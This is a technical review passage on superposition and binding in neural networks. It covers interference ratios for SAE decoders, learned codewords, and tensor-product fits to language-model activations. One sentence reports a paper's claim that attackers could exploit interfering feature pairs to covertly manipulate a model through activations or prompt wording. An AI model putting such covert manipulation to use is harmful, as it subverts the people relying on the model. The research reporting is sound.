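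Borobia and colleagues repeated the experiment at several widths, as part of a set of 400 small networks that includes untrained controls. They measured the ratio and a worst-case limit, the "collision frontier". A frontier of 4.5 means that every feature has a linear score with a threshold that correctly detects whether it is active in all sets of up to four active features. For at least one feature, no such score works in all sets of up to five. The table gives the results for networks with twice as many features as neurons.

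| Neurons (m) | Ratio, squared error | Ratio, fourth power | Ratio, random code | Frontier, squared error | Frontier, fourth power | Frontier, random code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

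The choice of loss makes far more difference than training itself. The squared-error networks have very high ratios because the features they ignore have short directions and almost no leverage. In networks with 50 neurons, the leverages ranged from 0.009 to 0.994. The fourth-power networks are slightly more even than random codes and can handle one or two more active features in the worst case.

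This advantage over random codes may not last at larger widths. The frontier of the fourth-power networks was 42% higher than that of random codes at 50 neurons but only 18% higher at 400. The random frontier grew almost exactly in proportion to √m, as the worst-case results for tied readouts would suggest, and the trained one grew more slowly. Borobia and colleagues cannot tell whether training has reached a real limit or whether the largest networks needed more than the 50,000 training steps given to every network. An earlier version of their paper claimed that the advantage grows with width. They have since withdrawn that claim, and have withdrawn or corrected seven other interpretations of their results.

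Another test examined whether the task rewards low interference. When a random code with 100 neurons was frozen and only the readout was trained, the trained readout had 1.92 times the squared interference of the best linear readout for that code, yet its loss on the task was 4.7 times lower. When the code could change as well, the interference was only 1.02 times the minimum, and the loss was still 8.4 times lower than with the least-interference readout. So training produced both low interference and good performance only when it could adjust the code.

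In the fourth-power networks, the network's own readout identified sets of active features more reliably than linear probes that Borobia and colleagues fitted afterwards. At 400 neurons, it worked with two more active features than the probes did. The readout was itself one of the linear probes that the fitting procedure could have chosen, so this result does not show that the network can do something a linear probe cannot. Borobia and colleagues conclude that their procedure failed to find that probe.

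### Codewords for 100 functions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim examined the fourth-power network's weights to find out what it had learned, because the ratio cannot show this. The weights fall into two groups. Most are slightly negative, averaging −0.02, and the rest are large and positive, averaging 0.34. The large weights connect each feature to a small set of neurons, which the researchers call the feature's codeword.

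Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. These counts vary much less than they would by chance. If each feature's codeword included each neuron independently with the same average probability, the standard deviations would be about 2.2 neurons per codeword and about 3.1 codewords per neuron. In VSA terms, the network has learned a sparse binary code, much like the positions that a Bloom filter assigns to a symbol, but with the codewords spread almost evenly across the neurons.

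Because of the small negative weights, two features that share no neuron have an overlap of about −0.09, calculated from the average weights with each direction scaled to length 1. Two features that share one neuron have an overlap of about 0.10. On average, two codewords share about half a neuron. The Welch bound for 100 directions in 50 dimensions is 0.10, so codewords that share at most one neuron come close to the most even code possible. By comparison, 100 random directions in 50 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.14, and the largest of their 4,950 overlaps is about 0.5.

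Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the feature by moving the activations that one feature produced to the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. The readout is nearly a scaled version of the code's pseudoinverse, the standard tool for undoing a linear map as well as possible. The readout also makes the outputs of all active features too small, which reduces the false outputs of inactive features.

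They then rebuilt the network from the list of codewords and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and the scale of a pseudoinverse readout. With the trained network's own codewords, the rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original. They also tried codewords they generated themselves, with five neurons each. In the "regular" sets, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. In some versions, they also swapped neurons between codewords to reduce the overlaps.

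| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| Regular codewords | 1.67 |
| Random codewords, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Regular codewords, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| The trained network's own codewords | 1.13 |
| Half of the functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

Random codewords provide most of the benefit, cutting the loss from 28 to 1.9 times the trained network's. Spacing the codewords evenly accounts for most of what remains, and the particular choice of codewords hardly matters. This is consistent with the inputs being equally frequent and independent, since placing any two particular features close together then has no advantage. The last 12% or so of the loss comes from finer adjustments to the weights and the readout, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. For instance, neurons that belong to more codewords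 have smaller weights, but the weights also vary when every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

The codewords come from one small network trained on one artificial task. Its features are known in advance because each is a separate input number, whereas in a language model researchers must first find the directions that represent features.

### Forty matrices from released models

Borobia and colleagues also computed the ratio for 40 matrices from released models. In their introduction they call all 40 SAE decoders, but their abstract and results table show that only 24 are. The columns of an SAE's decoder are the directions it has learned, and the units that use them are called latents. The other 16 are weight matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M. Their columns are the directions that individual neurons in its feed-forward layers add to the model's activation vector.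 Before computing anything, Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to length 1, because shortening a direction lowers its leverage. The ratios for the squared-error networks above reflect differences in length as well, so they are not comparable with these:

| Matrices | Number | Directions per dimension (n/m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE decoders for three Qwen models | 11 | 16 | 1.0055–1.2018 |
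| SAE decoders for Pythia-160m | 3 | 5.3–85.3 | 1.0674–1.0749 |
| SAE decoders for SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 64 | 1.0105–1.1351 |
| Neuron output directions of LFM2.5-350M | 16 | 4.5 | from 1.0083 |
| SAE decoders for an untrained SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 64 | 1.0038–1.0065 |
| Random codes | 7 | 4.5–85.3 | 1.0000–1.0005 |

All 40 matrices from trained models have a higher ratio than the random code of the same shape, so the best linear readout has more interference. The differences are mostly small, with a median ratio of about 1.06 for the 24 SAE decoders. The highest ratio is 1.2018, for a decoder with 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. A random code with the same number of directions would have as much interference in about 3,440 dimensions.

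The ratio depended more on the layer than on the number of latents. In Qwen3-8B, the SAE for layer 17 had a ratio of 1.2018, while one for layer 30 had a ratio of 1.0178. In Pythia-160m, going from 5.3 to 85.3 directions per dimension barely changed the ratio. The ratio was lowest in the deepest layer measured in the Qwen models, but not in the other models.

Leverage also sets a limit on how many active features a code can handle in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues prove that if a feature has a leverage h of at most 1/2, no linear score with a threshold can detect it in all sets of up to k active features once

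k ≥ 1 + √((n − 1)h/(1 − h)).

For a random code with 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this happens at about k = 67. The 40 matrices reached their limits at k between 13 and 45, which is 4 to 40 fewer active features than the matching random codes. This limit is a worst case for a single feature, and it comes from the same leverages as the ratio, so it isn't independent evidence. Most of the matching random codes would also fail this test with the 50 or 64 latents that these SAEs use at once. Borobia and colleagues did not test whether the difference affects reconstruction, steering or any other practical use of SAEs.

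An SAE might produce uneven directions whatever it is trained on. To test this, Borobia and colleagues used two sets of SAEs released by EleutherAI. Both sets used the same training procedure, text and layers, but one was for the trained SmolLM2-135M and the other for a copy with random weights. In all ten layers, the SAE for the trained model had the higher ratio. The highest ratio for the untrained copy was 1.0065, slightly above the 1.0001 of a random code. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model has learned. Their conclusion rests on a single pair of models, the only such pair they know of.

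### Interference that transfers between language models

A more specific test of randomness is whether the same features interfere in different models. If two models had independent random codes, the 1% of feature pairs that interfered most in the first model would be no more likely than other pairs to interfere in the second.

In *Signal in the Noise* (ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues looked for pairs of SAE features that have unrelated meanings but whose directions interfere strongly. They report that these interference patterns transfer across model architectures and training methods, and they conclude that superposition in large language models is not random. The interference also affects what the models write. In their example, the model continues a sentence about someone's brother trying a new recipe while the researchers push its activations along the direction for "Beethoven".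 They argue that an attacker could exploit such pairs to manipulate a model covertly, by changing either its activations or the wording of a prompt.

Independent random codes cannot explain this transfer. One possible explanation is that models learn from similar text, so the same correlations may shape their codes. Gong and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They interpret the pairs as stable associations that people don't fully understand and that the models mostly fail to identify when prompted. In that case, the features only seem unrelated to us, and their overlap may be useful to the model. Another possible explanation is that SAEs for different models make similar mistakes, such as mixing the same two features into one direction.

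### Are these the network's own directions?

The results for the 24 decoders and for transfer between models depend on an SAE's directions being informative about the network's code. Many sets of directions may reconstruct the activations well, and an SAE can split one of the network's features among several latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, note that even SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features.

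An SAE can score well even when its directions contain little information about the network. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs had to keep their directions close to their random initial values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

The finding does not imply that the released SAEs have random directions, since all 24 have higher ratios than random codes. But it weakens the comparison between the trained and the untrained SmolLM2. The SAEs for the untrained model may have low ratios because their directions hardly moved while the SAEs were being trained. The comparison would then show only that an SAE's directions move further when the model has been trained, not that the model's own code is uneven.

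Splitting could also explain part of the excess. If an SAE uses ten latents for slightly different versions of one feature, their directions are close together and share little more than one dimension, so each has low leverage. The network might store that feature only once. Latents that are never active cause a similar problem. Borobia and colleagues point out that these latents still count in the calculation, so two SAEs that do exactly the same thing can have different ratios.

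The 16 matrices from LFM2.5-350M avoid these problems because they are part of the language model. They also have higher ratios than random codes, which suggests that SAEs are not the only source of uneven directions. However, their columns belong to neurons, so if the neurons are polysemantic, the columns are not feature directions.

Peng and colleagues provide the best evidence that SAE directions reflect something real. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most k "atomic" features from a fixed list, and prove that an SAE with too few latents should recover the most common ones first. SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different texts, should therefore share many features. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. When they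 trained SAEs on five different collections of text, any two of these SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. For PCA directions, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

These results are hard to explain if SAE directions are mostly leftovers from a random start. But 41% to 74% of the features had no match in an SAE trained on other text, and Peng and colleagues did not examine the hidden layers of text-generating models. Their theory also assumes that no weighted sum of up to 2k directions is much shorter than the vector of its strengths, which is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property. Random codes meet this condition if they are wide enough, but antipodal pairs violate it.

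## Do language models combine vectors as a vector symbolic architecture does?

To represent "the chef will see the actor", a network has to record who sees whom as well as which words occurred. A plain sum of word vectors loses who sees whom, just as it loses the order of the numbers in the earlier example of 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1. VSAs preserve this information with binding, and several researchers have looked for the same operation in language models. The main difficulty is that a formula with binding can describe a network's activations well even if the network does not bind anything.

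### Binding 2, 1 and 7 to their positions

Smolensky's tensor product representations bind a symbol, called the filler, to its position, called the role, by multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. This is the simplest binding operation to analyse. For the sequence 2, 1, 7, the fillers could be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the roles for the first, second and third positions could be (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Each bound pair is then a grid with two rows and three columns, and adding the grids gives the representation of the sequence.

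| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in first position | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 in second position | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 7 in third position | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum for 2, 1, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Sum for 2, 7, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |

The two sequences now have different sums. To read the second position, we use the unbinding vector (0, 1, −1), whose inner product is 1 with the second role and 0 with the other two. Its inner products with the two rows of the sum for 2, 1, 7 are 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 1 = 1, which gives (0, 1), the filler for 1. For 2, 7, 1, they are 1 − 0 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1, which gives (1, 1), the filler for 7.

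Unbinding is exact in this example even though the roles overlap. As Zhang and McCoy explain, exact unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. With more roles than dimensions, each readout also contains some of the other fillers.

The drawback of tensor products is their size. Binding a filler with 100 entries to a role with 20 produces 2,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role multiplies the size again. Many VSAs therefore use an operation that keeps the original length, such as position-by-position multiplication for vectors with entries of ±1. Multiplying the bundle by a role vector then cancels that role, because every entry squared is 1, and leaves the filler plus noise from the other bound pairs.

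### What binding does to interference

The inner product of two tensor products is the inner product of their fillers times the inner product of their roles. With vectors of length 1, binding therefore can't increase the overlap between two symbols. If fillers and roles are random vectors with 64 entries each, two pairs with different fillers and different roles typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016, the same as two random vectors with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Two pairs that share a filler or a role overlap by about 0.125.

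When binding multiplies vectors element by element, all bound pairs overlap by about 1/√m, whether or not they share a part. A bundle of k bound pairs is then as noisy as a bundle of k unbound symbols, but there are more vectors to distinguish because every symbol can occur in every role. A sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 200,000 possible word-position pairs. At a 1% risk of error, the earlier capacity bound rises only from 2,210 to about 2,690 dimensions, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. A reader who unbinds one position at a time has to compare each result with only 10,000 words.

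A network could also record word order without binding, by learning a separate direction for every pair, such as "chef as subject". This would need about as many dimensions as binding, since the number of vectors to distinguish is the same. Binding has the advantage of building all the pairs from one vector per word and one per role, so a system that has learned "chef" and "object" can represent "chef as object" without having encountered it. Zhang and McCoy consider the number of separate concepts that language would require without binding "hopelessly large". Showing that a network uses binding would require evidence that the same filler vector recurs in different roles and that later layers can separate it from its role.

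### Looking for bundles in GPT-2's weights

In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) looked for binding and bundling in the weights of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activation vectors. In their account, multiplying a vector by a matrix M binds it, so the sum Mc₁ + c₂ records which of two concepts came first. Each layer of GPT-2 adds its output to a running activation vector, which they treat as a bundle.

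They first tested whether the model's vectors are nearly orthogonal by multiplying several weight matrices by their own transposes. The products for the word embeddings, the attention matrices and the feed-forward output weights all had a strong diagonal, as near-orthogonality requires. But large matrices of random numbers also pass this test, so it would probably not distinguish GPT-2 from an untrained network. The embeddings were not entirely random, since variants of the word "the" pointed in similar directions.

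Knittel and colleagues' main experiment examined the input weights of individual neurons. If a neuron should respond to any of several words, its weights could be the sum of those words' embeddings. A slightly negative bias would make the neuron active when at least one of the words is present, and a more negative bias would require two or more. For each neuron, they built an unweighted sum of vectors, adding a vector only if it brought the sum closer to the neuron's weights. For the first layer, the vectors were mainly word embeddings. For later layers, the vectors included the directions that earlier neurons and attention heads write to the activation vector.

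In the first layer, the sums had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the weights for more than 80% of neurons, and at least 0.3 for more than 95%. In the middle layers, the similarity was at least 0.3 for 30% to 50% of neurons. Most sums contained up to 40 vectors. A cosine of 0.5 means that the sum accounts for a quarter of the weight vector's squared length, and a cosine of 0.3 means that it accounts for 9%.

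Knittel and colleagues do not report a comparison with random weights, so these figures are hard to interpret. They avoided weighted sums because enough nearly orthogonal vectors with suitable weights can reproduce any vector. But an unweighted sum can also come fairly close to any vector if its members are chosen from a long list. By a rough estimate, the 20 vectors that best match an arbitrary direction, out of 50,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, each have a cosine of about 0.13 with it, and their sum has a cosine of about 0.5. The sum of the best five has a cosine of about 0.3. This is not an exact baseline, because GPT-2's embeddings are not random and the actual search had extra restrictions, but chance could account for much of the reported similarity.

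Some individual neurons are better evidence. The weights of one neuron in the second layer matched the reversed output directions of just two first-layer neurons with a cosine of 0.91, far more than two chance matches could produce. Another neuron's weights resembled a sum of first names such as "Chris", "Kevin" and "Jeff", with a cosine of 0.69. Neuronpedia, a website that describes neurons, also labels this one as responding to first names. In one experiment, setting a neuron's output to zero lowered the score of "to" as the next word after "In relation" but not after "I was listening", as its weights had suggested.

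These examples support the idea that some neurons read sums of directions. The evidence for binding is weaker, because any matrix transforms the vectors it multiplies, and the experiments did not test whether a later layer reverses the transformation to recover a filler. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They note that they studied only one small model and that their search assumes single neurons have fairly distinct functions.

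### Attention as unbinding

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) applies the comparison to attention, the step in which a language model moves information between tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value. Attention compares one token's query with the keys of the available tokens and returns an average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. Dhayalkar interprets the keys as roles, the values as fillers and the comparison with the query as a soft form of unbinding.

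A simplified form of attention matches the tensor-product example exactly. Let rⱼ be the key of token j, aⱼ its value and q the query. If we leave out the softmax that normalises the matches, the output is

Σ (rⱼ · q) aⱼ = (Σ aⱼrⱼᵀ) q.

The expression in brackets is a sum of tensor products, and q has the function of the unbinding vector.

With the softmax, the two sides are no longer equal. A standard transformer also has less need for binding at this step. A VSA has to put all its pairs into one vector of fixed size and separate them later. A transformer keeps each token's key and value in separate memory, so a query can select one value without extracting it from a sum. The head outputs the value without its key, so later layers can identify the value's role only if the head marks it in some other way. Knittel and colleagues suggest that the head's output matrix does this by binding the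 value again.

Dhayalkar describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis and lists its contributions as an interpretation, a taxonomy, a framework and a research agenda, with no new experiments. The empirical support comes from earlier studies, which found, for example, that some attention heads track syntax and others track position. This specialisation is compatible with Dhayalkar's account, but also with many others. Dhayalkar also lists ways real attention differs from a VSA: keys overlap, heads have several functions, and attention often spreads over many tokens. According to the paper, such interference could explain why language models reason inconsistently. Testing this would require measuring the interference in a model and showing that it predicts the model's errors.

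### A probe trained to produce bound vectors

*Hyperdimensional Probe* takes a different approach by training an encoder to translate a model's activations into VSA vectors. The inputs are analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". The researchers take the activations at the final token from the second half of the model's layers and compress them into one vector. A three-layer neural network with 55 to 71 million parameters then converts it into a vector with 4,096 entries. The training target is

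sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso),

where each word stands for a random ±1 vector from a codebook of 2,996, and ⊙ is multiplication position by position. To find the answer, the researchers multiply the encoder's output by the vector for Mexico and look for the most similar vector in the codebook, which should be "peso".

For Llama 3.1-8B, the encoder got 94% of the signs right, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. The appropriate baseline is higher than 50%, because two random ±1 vectors disagree in half of their positions, where their sum is zero. If zeros count as −1, three quarters of the target's entries are −1, so a constant output of −1 would get 75% of the signs right, with a cosine of 0.5. Consistent with this, when the researchers shuffled the inputs as a control, the encoder's outputs became nearly constant and negative, with a cosine of about 0.5.

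The researchers tested the encoders for six language models on the same word pairs in a different template, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They compared the results with those from a sparse autoencoder and from logit attribution, which applies a model's output head to its intermediate activations. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Method | Training includes the correct answers | Result |
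|---|---|---|
| Hyperdimensional probe | Yes | Correct answer ranked first in 83% of cases |
| SAE, ten most active latents | No | Correct answer among them in 46% |
| Logit attribution | No | Correct answer and its key (such as Mexico) in 26%, correct answer alone in another 26% |

The comparison favours the probe because only the probe was trained on correct answers. Comparing it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same answers would be fairer and would show whether the VSA format improves accuracy. The researchers chose not to compare their probe with other supervised probes because they considered the approaches fundamentally different.

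The binding also comes from the training targets. If the encoder learns to produce Mexico ⊙ peso, multiplying its output by Mexico will give peso, regardless of how the language model represents the two words. A nonlinear network with tens of millions of parameters could translate many kinds of representation into this format. Successful unbinding therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to construct the bound vector, but not that the language model binds the words.

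The encoder may even supply the answer itself. The test uses word pairs from the training data, so an encoder could recognise from the activations that the input is about Mexico and currencies, then output the pair it had learned. In nearly half of the cases, the correct answer was not among Llama 4 Scout's five most likely next words, but the probe found the answer and its key in 70% of these. The language model may have represented an answer it did not give, or the encoder may have memorised it. Shuffling the inputs cannot separate these explanations, because it would also prevent the encoder from recognising "Mexico". Testing the probe on word pairs that were absent from training could separate them.

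The failures are ambiguous for the same reason. The next table shows how often the probe found no concept, averaged over Llama 4 Scout and OLMo-2, and how common each type of analogy was in the corpus.

| Type of analogy | Share of the corpus | No concept found |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological modifiers ("agree" to "agreement") | 30% | 1.0% |
| Verbal and grammatical forms ("seeing" to "saw") | 27% | 1.9% |
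| Factual knowledge | 17% | 5.3% |
| Semantic relations | 15% | 7.0% |
| Mathematics ("80" to "160") | 6% | 89.5% |
| Semantic hierarchies ("limousine" to "car") | 5% | 34.8% |

The researchers suggest that the models represent less when a task requires abstract reasoning. But the failures were also most common for the two types with the fewest examples, so the cause may instead be that the encoder had less opportunity to learn those pairs.

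A second experiment used bundling without binding. The researchers trained encoders to predict the sum of the vectors for the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a question, then applied them before and after the language model answered. For Llama 3.1, the extracted concepts became 4.8% less similar to the question overall, and 8.0% less similar when the answer was wrong. The researchers suggest the model lost focus on the question. This evidence is only correlational, and answer quality correlated weakly, at 0.2, with the share of question concepts that remained. Because the encoder translates in only one direction, the researchers cannot use the main method to change a concept and observe the effect on the answer. The paper describes a separate two-way design for steering a model's text.

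### Fitting tensor products to hidden states

Zhang and McCoy test a more restrictive formula. Their tensor product encoder sums the tensor products of an input's filler–role pairs, then applies a linear map and adds a constant offset. Training adjusts the fillers, roles, map and offset so that the result matches a frozen network's activation vectors as closely as possible.

Zhang and McCoy first applied the formula to small recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. On average, it explained 94% of the variance in the networks' final encoder states. When they replaced these states with the fitted vectors, the networks produced the correct output 99.97% of the time, so whatever the formula missed hardly affected performance on the task.

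For larger models, they used sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. They fitted the formula to the vectors that three embedding models produced for the sentences, and to the final-layer activations of three language models at the full stop. On sentences held out from training, the formula explained the following shares of the variance (R²).

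| Model | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |

Zhang and McCoy specified the roles of subject, verb and object by hand, and every sentence followed the same template. They did this to study how a model combines concepts without also having to discover which concepts it represents. As a result, the fit cannot show that a model would divide more varied sentences into the same roles.

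A high R² is also weak evidence for binding. The sentences contain 82 different words and 159 word–role pairs: 77 subjects, five verbs and 77 objects. The fitted fillers have 128 or 256 entries and the roles have four, so the tensor products of all the pairs can be linearly independent. The linear map can then turn each pair into any vector. The formula is therefore as flexible as giving every word–role pair its own arbitrary vector and adding the three vectors for each sentence. A good fit shows that the three words make roughly separate contributions, but the vectors for "chef as subject" and "chef as object" could still be unrelated.

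The formula leaves 26% to 36% of the variance in the language models' activations unexplained. Each sentence determines its activation vector, so if training found the best fit, this remainder comes mostly from interactions between the words, which no formula that adds up separate contributions could capture. The experiment has little bearing on superposition. Its 159 pairs are fewer than the dimensions of any of these models, so their vectors need not overlap.

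### Probes and autoencoders built from the fit

If activations have the fitted structure, a linear probe can be calculated instead of trained. Zhang and McCoy approximately invert the linear map, unbind the chosen role and compare the result with the fillers. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single linear probe. For Qwen3-8B, the calculated probes identified the subject, verb and object with 98% to 100% accuracy, almost the same as trained probes. For ModernBERT, the calculated probe for the subject reached 90%, compared with 99% for the trained one.

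Zhang and McCoy suggest that trained probes for different roles may use shared fillers, because the calculated probes do. But the linear map can adapt to each pair separately, so a fit with shared fillers would be possible even if the model did not share them.

They also constructed SAEs with one latent for each word–role pair. These explained 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than most trained SAEs. For OLMo-2, the constructed SAE explained 98%, although the formula it came from explained only 64%. Zhang and McCoy point out that the formula treats each pair as present or absent, while an SAE can give its latents any positive strength. An SAE can therefore reconstruct parts of an activation vector that the words in the sentence do not predict, so its reconstruction score is weaker evidence for the formula than the formula's own R².

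### Changing the subject of a sentence

The strongest test of whether a model uses the fitted structure is to intervene on its activations. In one of Zhang and McCoy's prompts, a linguist will see a student, and the model must complete a second sentence about who will see the student. Another prompt replaces the linguist with an actor. Standard activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into the model's run on the other to see whether the answer changes. Zhang and McCoy instead used a formula fitted to each layer to calculate the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", and added that difference to the existing activation.

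In all three language models, the calculated replacements had almost the same effects as the copied ones, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and token positions. So the fitted vectors influence the models' answers. But a list of separate vectors could often give the same replacements. At the token for the subject, for example, the model has processed only "the" and the occupation, so one vector per occupation would be enough.

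Word–role pairs missing from the training data provide a more specific test of binding. A list of separate vectors has no entry for a missing pair, while a formula with shared fillers can construct one from the same word in another role. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy withheld some pairs during fitting and found that the formula generalised to them. This is the best evidence in these studies that a word's representations in different roles are related. But they would also be related if each word contributed part of the same vector in every role, as in a plain bundle. To help rule this out, researchers could patch in a calculated vector for a withheld pair, such as "chef as object", and check whether the model then names the chef as the object rather than the subject.
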